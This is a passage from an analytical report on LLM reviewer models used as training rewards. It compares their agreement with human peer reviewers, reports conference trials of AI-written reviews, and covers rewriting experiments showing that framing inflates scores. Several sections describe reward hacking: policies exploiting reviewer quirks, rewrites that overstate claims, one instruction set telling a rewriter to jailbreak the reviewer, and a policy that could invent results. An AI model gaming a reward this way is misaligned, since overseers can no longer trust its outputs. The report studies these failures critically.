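| NeurIPS 2021 experiment | Committee averages | 0.59 | 0.26 with four reviewers, 0.32 with three |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears. The ICLR 2026 figures may be lowest because reviewers gave those scores before the rebuttal and before discussing the papers.

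Discussion can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 NeurIPS scores from 2014 and found that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from the paper and half from the individual reviewer's opinion. The model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers and about 0.75 between averages of three. Cortes and Lawrence treated the 0.50 as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees, but the relevant prediction is the 0.75 for averages, which is well above what they observed.

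One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, and a statistical model then treats their agreement as information about the paper. Huang found a similar problem with the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers. A simulation fitted to the 2021 scores implied that two four-person committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers, while the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that received decisions. Discussion could explain the gap, but Huang found that randomness in area chairs' decisions could explain it too. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the discussion period.

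Reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. When they looked up citations seven years later, they found essentially no correlation (0.05) between review scores and the citation counts of accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

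### CycleReviewer against one human reviewer

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer predicts scores better than an individual human reviewer. For each test paper, they set aside one reviewer at random and used the average of the remaining reviewers' scores as the target. The score of the reviewer set aside differed from this target by 1.16 points on average, and CycleReviewer's by 0.92. The mean squared errors were 2.34 for the human reviewers and 1.43 for CycleReviewer.

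These numbers work out to reductions of about 21% and 39%, but the paper states 26.89% and 48.77%. Even CycleReviewer's smaller errors against the full panel, 0.87 and 1.25, give reductions of only 25% and 47%.

The comparison also favors CycleReviewer for reasons unrelated to its judgment. A single human score contains all of that reviewer's noise, while CycleReviewer averages the scores of several simulated referees. It also learned where the middle of the range lies from thousands of scores, and predictions near the middle have a large advantage in squared error.

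To estimate the noise in the target, suppose that each human score is the paper's consensus score, meaning the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give, plus independent noise. If the target is the average of three other reviewers' scores, the human error of 2.34 equals 4/3 of the noise variance, which is therefore about 1.76. Averaging three scores leaves a third of that variance in the target, which adds about 0.59 to the expected error of any prediction.

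A person who gives every paper the conference average, without reading any of them, has an error equal to the variance of the consensus plus 0.59. Huang estimates that differences between papers accounted for 33% to 41% of the variation in ICLR 2024 scores, depending on how the calculation treats withdrawn papers. That puts the variance of the consensus at roughly 0.9 to 1.2. Taking it as 1 gives these results:

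| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.34 (measured) |
| The same score for every paper | 1.6 |
| Average of two new human reviewers | 1.5 |
| CycleReviewer | 1.43 (measured) |
| One human reviewer's score, moved toward the average | 1.2 |
| Average of three new human reviewers | 1.2 |
| The consensus itself | 0.6 |

The constant guess has an error about a third lower than the human reviewer's, and CycleReviewer's error is only modestly lower than that. Moving the human reviewer's score toward the conference average cuts its error almost in half, to below CycleReviewer's. For example, if the average is 5.5, an 8 becomes a 6.4. This adjustment adds no information about the paper and leaves the ranking of papers unchanged. If the target uses two other reviewers instead of three, the constant guess has an error of about 1.8, but the order of the rows stays the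 same.

CycleReviewer still does much more than guess the average. It predicted the conference's decision correctly for 74.2% of test papers, compared with 75.4% for an individual human reviewer. With 782 papers, a difference that small could easily be chance. The human reviewer also had an advantage, because the area chair considered that reviewer's score along with others.

GPT-4o got 52.6% of decisions right, with an F1 score of 34.5 averaged over accepted and rejected papers. A model that gave every paper the same verdict would score almost exactly the same, so the test set must have been close to evenly split, which made it hard to pass by guessing.

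Weng and colleagues also found that CycleReviewer's average scores fell mostly between 4 and 7, much like the human averages. An error of 1.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 with the consensus if CycleReviewer's averages vary as much as human ones do, but the correlation could be nearer 0.4 if they vary much less. Preference pairs depend on this correlation, but the comparison with human reviewers covers only errors and decisions.

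### Later tests of reviewer models

The team behind AI Scientist built its own reviewer model, the Automated Reviewer, on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews of each paper, and the model then acts as an area chair and makes a decision. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a separate set from 2025, whose decisions o4-mini could not have seen in training. They compared it with the committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment:

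| Measure | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. On this measure the model matches a human committee, which is a higher standard than the single reviewer in Weng and colleagues' comparison. Its plain accuracy is lower than the committee's, and on the older papers it is 65%, the same as a rule that rejects every paper.

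The committee mistakenly rejects many papers that another committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer mistakenly accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Of the 2025 papers it would accept, ICLR had rejected about 44%. The AUC, which was 0.65 for the 2025 papers, is a better guide for preference pairs because it doesn't depend on the acceptance threshold.

Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the model (0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on the 2025 ones) than for the human committees (0.49). They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers come from different conferences. The acceptance rates also differ, and F1 rises with the share of accepted papers. With the same error rates, the human committees would have had an F1 score of about 0.57 on the 2025 sample, where about 44% of papers were accepted.

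#### AI-written reviews submitted to ICLR

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.15 with those of individual human reviewers, but 0.49 with each other.

They also examined reviews actually submitted to the conference. Detection software had labeled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with at least one AI-generated review and at least one other, the average score from the other reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the AI-generated ones.

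Averaging probably explains part of that gap too. Most of these papers had more human reviews than AI-generated ones, so the human average was less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each kind, the gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.05 (0.80 against 0.75). Both kinds of score also fed into the decisions they were supposed to predict, and nobody knows which models or instructions the reviewers used. The AUCs are therefore evidence of how AI-written reviews fared at one conference, but a poor estimate of how well any particular reviewer model would perform as a reward.

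#### Six models on ARR submissions

Hatzel and colleagues tested six models, each with five sets of instructions. ARR reviewers score papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The best of the thirty combinations had a mean absolute error of 0.65, barely better than the 0.68 from giving every paper a 2.5. The average human error was 0.25.

The human figure probably overstates how well reviewers agree. Most rejected papers in the dataset had only one review, yet the human error on rejected papers was 0.04, which makes sense only if many scores were compared with themselves. The models' correlations also overstate agreement, because Hatzel and colleagues compared each model score with whichever human score was closest to it. The best model, Qwen3.6-35B, reached 0.28 on this measure, averaged over the five sets of instructions. Human reviewers had a correlation of 0.26, calculated without choosing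 the closest score.

Agreement on the content of the reviews was moderate. According to a language-model judge, GPT-5.4 mentioned 48% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised for accepted papers and 54% for rejected ones.

The scores were also unstable. Hatzel and colleagues had four of the models review every paper three times with the same instructions. Average agreement with human reviewers was nearly the same in each run, but the scores of individual papers varied. For 40.5% of papers, at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and for 22.1% the highest and lowest were more than half a point apart. In another test, Qwen3.6-35B scored unedited papers repeatedly, and 27% of them scored higher the last time than the first, while 28% scored lower.

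When two drafts are similar, scoring them again could easily reverse the preference pair. This is relatively easy to fix by scoring each draft several times and averaging the scores. Averaging helps less with changes to the instructions, which moved a model's mean error by up to 0.25 points. No single set of instructions worked best for every model.

### Inflated and compressed scores

Many reviewer models give higher scores than people do. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Both models had instructions to keep extremely high standards.

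The size and direction of the error depend on the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points too high, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point too low, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was too harsh at all three conferences in the study.

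The sample of papers matters too. Li and colleagues deliberately included many accepted papers, some of them chosen for talks, while Baumann and colleagues sampled submissions at random. If models mostly overrate weak papers, a random sample will show more score inflation.

There is some evidence that reviewer models' scores agree with those of human reviewers. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and found that it overrated papers with low human scores but came close to the human scores on better ones. They had tried to prevent inflation by giving the model, for each possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all its human reviewers.

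Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect reviewer. A paper with very low scores often had unusually harsh reviewers, and a new human panel would probably score it higher. Scores from two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.59, so a paper that one committee scored two points below average would typically be only about 1.2 points below average with the other. The same effect should lower the best papers' scores. If the model is also somewhat lenient, that would cancel the drop for the best papers and further raise the scores of the worst, which matches what Zhu and colleagues found.

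For a SimPO loop, score compression is a more serious problem than leniency. If a model scores nearly every draft between 6 and 7, the score gaps that reflect real differences in quality shrink, but the random variation between runs may not, so chance determines more of the preference labels.

### Correcting for noisy human scores

A correlation of 0.15 with human reviewers sounds close to useless, but it partly reflects how noisy the human scores are. If single human scores correlate with each other at 0.14, even a perfect predictor of the consensus would correlate with them at only √0.14, or about 0.37. Dividing by that limit estimates how well a model tracks the consensus:

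correlation with the consensus = correlation with single human scores / √(correlation between human scores)

For Baumann and colleagues' models, this gives 0.147 / √0.137, or about 0.40. A single human reviewer's correlation with the consensus is 0.37, so by this estimate the models rank papers about as well as one human reviewer, even though their scores are inflated.

The two reviewer models differed widely in how well they agreed with human reviewers. GPT-5.1's correlation with single human scores was 0.26, or 0.70 after the correction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.12, or 0.32 after the correction. The pooled correlation of 0.147 is lower than the average of the two uncorrected correlations, probably because pooling counts the 1.2-point gap between the models' mean scores as error. A training loop with one reviewer model would not have that problem.

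All these estimates are rough. Even if the 359 pairs of human scores in the sample were independent, the correlation between human reviewers could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.24, which would put the corrected figure of 0.40 between 0.30 and 0.80. Using the correlation between human reviewers from the whole conference, 0.18, lowers the corrected figure to 0.35.

The correction also assumes that human reviewers' errors are independent. If most reviewers are too easily impressed by polished writing, that bias becomes part of the consensus, and a model scores higher for sharing it. The corrected figure therefore measures agreement with the judgments human reviewers share, which may still differ from a paper's scientific merit.

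#### Pairs and ensembles

The pair accuracy formula from the theory of preference labels converts these correlations into how often a model picks the paper with the higher consensus score from a pair. A correlation of 0.40 gives 63%, while the uncorrected 0.15 would have given 55%. Individually, GPT-5.1 would pick correctly about 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%.

Averaging helps human reviewers much more than it helps models, because the models agree with each other so strongly. The next table assumes that every human reviewer has a correlation of 0.37 with the consensus and 0.14 with other human reviewers, while every model has correlations of 0.40 with the consensus and 0.49 with other models:

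| Reviewers averaged | Human reviewers: correlation | Human reviewers: right on a pair | Models: correlation | Models: right on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 62% | 0.40 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 71% | 0.51 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 82% | 0.55 | 69% |

The human columns approach a perfect score by definition, since the consensus is the average score from an unlimited number of human reviewers. But the models' ceiling of about 0.57 is a real limitation. The calculation also assumes sixteen different models, and repeated reviews from one model would probably agree with each other more closely.

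Adding a weaker model can also make an ensemble worse. After correction, GPT-5.1's scores correlate with the consensus at 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.32. An equal average of the two would correlate at about 0.59, less than GPT-5.1 alone.

The two models' scores correlated at 0.49. If the models agreed only because both track the human consensus, the correlation would be about 0.70 × 0.32, or 0.22. More than half of their agreement seems to come from something that human reviewers don't share. This could be real differences in quality that human reviewers miss, such as errors in a long appendix, or it could be a common taste in writing or a common blind spot. Baumann and colleagues also found that the models' reviews were unusually alike in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the submitted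 ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

### From submitted papers to optimized drafts

The papers in these agreement studies were not written to score well with the reviewer model. Agreement with human reviewers on such papers can depend on cues that stop being useful once a policy starts optimizing for them.

A reviewer model could agree with human reviewers to some extent simply by preferring full-length papers. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, rejected papers were spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000 words, while many accepted ones were around 7,500. This preference would not help the model choose between two full-length drafts, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to reach the preferred length without reporting anything more.

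A model's agreement with human reviewers also falls when the papers are more alike. With its best instructions, Qwen3.6-35B's scores correlated at 0.39 with human scores across all the ARR papers, but at only 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones. Part of its overall agreement came from telling the two groups apart. The 0.40 estimated from ICLR submissions is therefore probably too high for three drafts of one paper, which are likely to be even more alike.

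Human scores may not be much help either once a policy learns to avoid obvious failures, because its drafts then move into the range where reviewers disagree most about what is better. Among accepted ARR papers, human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.21, compared with 0.41 among rejected papers, though the second figure comes from only 26 papers.

A more direct problem arises when models agree with each other but not with people, because training on one model's scores can then raise another's without impressing human reviewers. Baumann et al. and Hatzel et al. both found that automated rewriting can raise reviewer models' scores without new experiments.

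Weng and colleagues checked CycleResearcher with a second reviewer model, which they trained on the 782 test papers and their reviews, data CycleReviewer had never seen. The second model gave CycleResearcher's papers an average of 5.29, close to CycleReviewer's 5.36. Weng and colleagues took this as a sign that CycleResearcher had learned real research skills instead of exploiting its reward.

The result makes it less likely that the policy is exploiting quirks CycleReviewer picked up from its particular training papers, which is one kind of reward hacking. But both reviewer models started from Mistral-Large-2 and were trained on reviews from the same conference and year, so they probably share many errors. A much harder test would have been to have the second model score the best-of-100 papers that CycleReviewer badly overrated, but Weng and colleagues don't report those scores.

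## Blind comparisons and conference trials of AI-written reviews

Reviewer models do much better when people judge their comments instead of their scores. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers reported that AI-written reviews had beaten reviews by well-paid experts in almost every comparison. Earlier, a large conference had given every paper an AI review, and the people who answered its survey preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. But the models didn't score papers in either trial, so both trials support using reviews differently from how CycleResearcher uses them.

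### Claude against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with the best human reviews the researchers could find. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that arranges reviews of faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Specialists in each field choose reviewers from other institutions. The service pays these reviewers well and tells them that good work is likely to lead to another assignment. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, without focusing on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

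The sample contained all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. For the matched review, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. For the tuned review, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, a model from a different developer, as its main judge. GPT-5.5 compared the two reviews in each pair overall and in whichever of seven areas applied to the paper, such as methods, framing and sources, and rated both from 0 to 10. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs each, without knowing which review came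 from a model.

GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. A separate check compared claims in the matched AI reviews and the human reviews with the manuscripts. AI claims were marked incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%), and human claims in 152 of 956 (15.9%).

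#### How far to trust the margin

The near-perfect record is the weakest part of the evidence because it comes from one language model judging another's work. King and Worthington tried to rule out the obvious explanations. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead among reviews of similar length and against human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They won at least 132 pairs even when GPT-5.5 could read the manuscript. But two models can share a standard for what a good review contains, such as a comment on every section, and rewriting the human reviews won't remove that shared standard. Li (2026) makes a similar objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing Baumann and colleagues.

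The editors' choices are better evidence, since a preference that only models share can't explain them. But the editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they had little way of telling whether a criticism was right or whether a review had missed the main problem. Their 30 judgments may also cover only ten pairs. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays two more complaints: that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' fields, and that almost all the papers were quantitative. Erz still credits King and Worthington with a wide range of robustness checks.

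Claude may also have benefited from hindsight. Some of the manuscripts date from 2019, and a model trained years later may have learned from work published since then. King and Worthington acknowledge this and tested for its effects.

The error rates are probably the most useful result because they depend least on taste. A claim counted as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. About one in six of the human reviewers' claims were incorrect, compared with about one in eighteen of Claude's. These rates don't measure whether the correct claims were important.

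King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing. Their study also didn't examine acceptance decisions, and Turner concludes that an accountable editor should still make those. King and Worthington want more evidence before anyone extends the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. They disclose a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, but add that the findings don't favor it.

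### Scientists check one criticism at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists with relevant expertise rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

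On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from that top reviewer. These results, from older models and much better-informed judges, support King and Worthington's main conclusion.

However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did. They led on the composite because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. Differences between the studies, including the models, the fields and the choice of the best human reviewer for each paper, could explain the conflicting results. Most of the AI errors came from not knowing a subfield's methods well, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious.

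Kim and colleagues allowed the AI reviewers at most five criticisms per paper, which probably helped their scores. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who reports only the strongest few points should have a higher share of good ones. If the top-rated human reviewers made about as many criticisms as the average human reviewer, they may still have given authors more good criticisms in total than the AI reviewers did.

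### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence ran the largest trial. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The AI reviews took less than a day to produce, cost less than a dollar per paper, and contained no scores or recommendations.

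The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python to test mathematics and code snippets, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it.

Authors and committee members could fill in a survey about any review they had received or read. They rated their agreement with nine statements from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews did better on six:

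| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Includes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Overemphasizes minor issues | 0.38 worse |

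The respondents considered AI reviews better at finding technical errors in papers but also more likely to contain technical errors themselves. A reviewer that makes many specific claims can both catch more errors and make more of them.

These ratings weren't blind, and respondents chose whether to take part. Authors rated only 575 AI reviews, or about one for every 40 papers. About 65% of the ratings of AI reviews came from ordinary program committee members, while about 65% of the ratings of human reviews came from authors, who may be harder to please when the review is of their own paper. Comparing the pooled averages therefore partly compares committee members with authors. That difference can't explain all of the AI reviews' advantage, which also appeared within each group and was larger among authors.

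53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### Two journals with opposite results

Two comparisons from 2026 used manuscripts that journals had handled. In the first, which King and Worthington summarize, Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. The human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points.

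The second, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half accepted and half rejected, along with their 77 human reviews. Two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. The *BMJ Open* study looked at what the reviews contained, while the cardiology editors rated their quality, and a clear, well-organized review can earn high ratings while raising fewer distinct points. This explanation fits a third study, described by Li, in which Lemberger and colleagues found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But the models and prompts probably mattered too, since the AAAI system was much more elaborate than a single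 request to a chatbot, and authors there preferred the AI reviews on most criteria.

Li also points out that nobody has tested AI reviews in an ordinary journal cycle, where authors have to answer every comment. Authors at AAAI could ignore a trivial complaint in the AI review, but a journal author who has to answer thirty of them may see a thorough reviewer less favorably.

### What AI reviewers notice and miss

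AI reviewers seem to be strongest on technical validity and weakest on originality and importance. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin and colleagues, 2025) compared what human and AI reviews focus on. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), it found that off-the-shelf models emphasized technical validity and overlooked novelty compared with human experts. The latter paper also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not.

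The AAAI trial found the same weakness in a newer and more elaborate system. In written feedback, the most common complaint was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one flaw inserted by a language model. Its reviews identified 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. A single prompt with no separate stages did worse on both, at 61% and 26%.

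The significance stage had caught 53% of those flaws, so the system lost some of them when it combined its findings into one review. These figures count the inserted flaws that a review caught but not its false alarms, so a reviewer that complained about everything would score well.

This weakness matters more for a score than for a list of comments. Kitch and Shah found that contribution counts most toward ICLR's overall scores, and contribution is the quality that AI reviewers judge worst. A list of technical errors can be useful even if the reviewer can't tell whether the paper is important.

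#### Similar reviews of different papers

Baumann and colleagues measured how much reviews resemble each other. They converted each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and language, and compared the vectors. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The first two rows below come from their 60-paper experiment, and the last covers all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026:

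| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Different papers | 0.47 | 0.65 (GPT-5.1), 0.55 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Different papers, submitted to ICLR | 0.467 (including AI-assisted) | 0.486 |

The models' reviews were still largely specific to each paper, since even GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were less alike than two people's reviews of the same paper. But the models often reused generic questions, such as how sensitive a method is to its settings. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions, the gap between human and AI reviews widened, so stock phrases in the summaries can't be the cause of that gap.

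The difference among submitted reviews is much smaller, perhaps because those reviewers used many models and prompts. A training loop normally uses one model with one set of instructions, so it resembles the experiment more closely.

Two reviewers can use similar language without raising the same problem, but Kim and colleagues compared the criticisms themselves and found a larger gap. The overlap was 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel can therefore bring in new points, but a second and third bring in fewer. A policy that revises thousands of papers in response to one reviewer model will keep receiving the same kinds of request, which may make its papers more alike.

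### Comments and scores as training signals

A reviewer can make only correct comments and still rank two drafts wrongly. Suppose Draft A lacks the one baseline that would test its main claim, while Draft B has a sound experiment but three confusing figures. A reviewer model flags all four problems but gives each about the same weight, so A gets a 6.0 and B gets a 5.4. An author could improve either draft by following the comments, but a preference pair made from the scores trains the policy to write more like A, which has the serious flaw.

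To score a paper, a reviewer has to weigh its problems against each other and against the value of its contribution. Both the AAAI respondents and the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found that AI reviewers did this badly.

An author can also filter the comments. If two of six criticisms are wrong, an author who checks them loses some time and fixes the other four problems. When a score is used as the training reward, the two mistaken criticisms may have lowered it, and the training process has no way to separate their effect from that of the other four.

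A model's comments and verdicts can diverge widely. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected comments and verdicts from ChatGPT-4o and Gemini on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while the two models recommended rejecting 2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with fabricated papers in which some AI reviewers raised concerns about research integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

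A good match with human scores doesn't guarantee good comments either. Kim and colleagues note that two reviews can make the same recommendation but identify entirely different problems.

#### Which designs use the comments

Most of the training methods described so far discard the text of the review:

| Design | What it uses from the review | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs (SimPO or DPO) | Which draft scored higher | A wrong ranking becomes a wrong label |
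| GRPO with reviewer scores | Each draft's score relative to its group | Consistent scoring biases become rewards |
| Best-of-N selection or a cutoff | The top score, or a pass or fail | Selection favors overrated drafts |
| Revision without training | The comments | The system acts on a mistaken comment |
| Training on revised drafts | The comments, through the changes they led to | The policy learns bad revisions along with good ones |

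CycleResearcher used the first and third designs, and AppliedScientist used the fourth. The fifth would fine-tune the policy on the revised drafts so that it learned to avoid the criticized mistakes in its first draft.

A developer could also pair each original draft with its revision and label the revision as better. The comments would then determine what changed between the two drafts, making the training signal much more specific than a comparison of two unrelated samples. But someone still has to confirm that the revision is an improvement. If the same reviewer model's score decides this, the design depends on that score again. It might be safer to check something narrower, such as whether the revision includes the missing baseline. The rubrics in Goel and colleagues' experiment worked somewhat like this, although they came from published papers instead of reviews.

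The evidence for comment-based training is still indirect. King and Worthington showed that judges prefer the AI reviews, and the AAAI survey found that people consider them useful. In written feedback, AAAI respondents most often praised guidance they could act on in a revision. None of these studies compared papers before and after authors acted on the reviews. A direct test would give some authors AI comments, some human comments and some no comments, and have experts compare the revised papers without knowing which comments each author had received.

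Comments also help only if the author can act on them. CycleResearcher's policy ran no experiments during training, so it could have responded to a complaint about a missing baseline only by inventing the result or rewording the claim. Even an accurate comment would then have made the paper more persuasive without improving its evidence.

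## Rewriting experiments: how style and framing move the score

A rewriting experiment measures how much a reviewer model's score depends on presentation. Researchers have a language model produce a content-preserving rewrite of a finished paper, which changes the wording and emphasis but leaves the methods and results alone. The reviewer model then scores both versions. Because the research is the same, any consistent difference in score must come from the writing.

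The comparison resembles the one that decides a preference pair, whose two drafts may differ in little except how they present the work.

The hard part is deciding what counts as content. Some researchers lock every table, equation and number, and others only instruct the rewriting model to preserve them. Under either rule, a rewrite can still change what the paper claims. For example, changing "more accurate on three of four datasets" to "consistently more accurate" makes the claim false, even though every number in the paper is still correct.

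### One automated rewrite

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI review of each, and had it rewrite them. They tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewer models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. For comparison, CycleResearcher's full training loop added 0.24 points, as scored by its own reviewer.

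Some of the 0.45 points came from changes that went beyond innocent rewording. One set of instructions told the rewriting model to try to jailbreak the reviewer, and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions never strictly limited the model to cosmetic changes. When they used a similar prompt without the parts that could lead to larger changes, they found no significant effect, though they also used a different reviewer model.

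The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests". They also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues represented the papers' abstracts and introductions as vectors, and the average similarity between different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

### Six ways to frame the same results

A full rewrite changes many things at once, so it can't show which change the reviewer model responds to. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six dimensions of writing separately. They chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly from very low to very high human scores, and had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrite each paper in both directions on each dimension. For example, one version stressed the favorable comparisons in the results and another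 played them down. Including some combined and repeated rewrites, this produced 4,080 manuscripts. Five reviewer models scored them, at a total cost of about $29,000.

| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
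| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

These are average changes from the original paper's score. Some combinations of rewriter, reviewer and instructions produced much larger changes. Presenting the evidence more strongly raised the average score by as much as 0.93, and claiming novelty more cautiously lowered it by as much as 0.73.

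Whether the language was plain or elaborate barely affected the reviewer models' scores, but how good the research sounded did affect them. For most of the models, changes in the overall score went with changes in the contribution or soundness score more than in the presentation score. Contribution and soundness are the worst scores for framing to affect, because the models then score a change in framing as if it were a change in the research.

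Rewriting didn't always raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewritten papers lower than the originals on average, although it too gave higher scores when evidence and novelty were framed more strongly.

The size of the effects depended on the reviewer model's first score, but not much on how highly human reviewers had rated the paper. With stronger evidence framing, papers that first scored between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points, while those between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. Much of this is probably regression to the mean, since a very low first score tends to rise on a second reading even without edits. The gap between the stronger and weaker versions is more reliable evidence, because both start from the same original.

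#### Strict instructions lower the scores but leave the effect

An obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer model to ignore presentation. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated every review with strict instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93.

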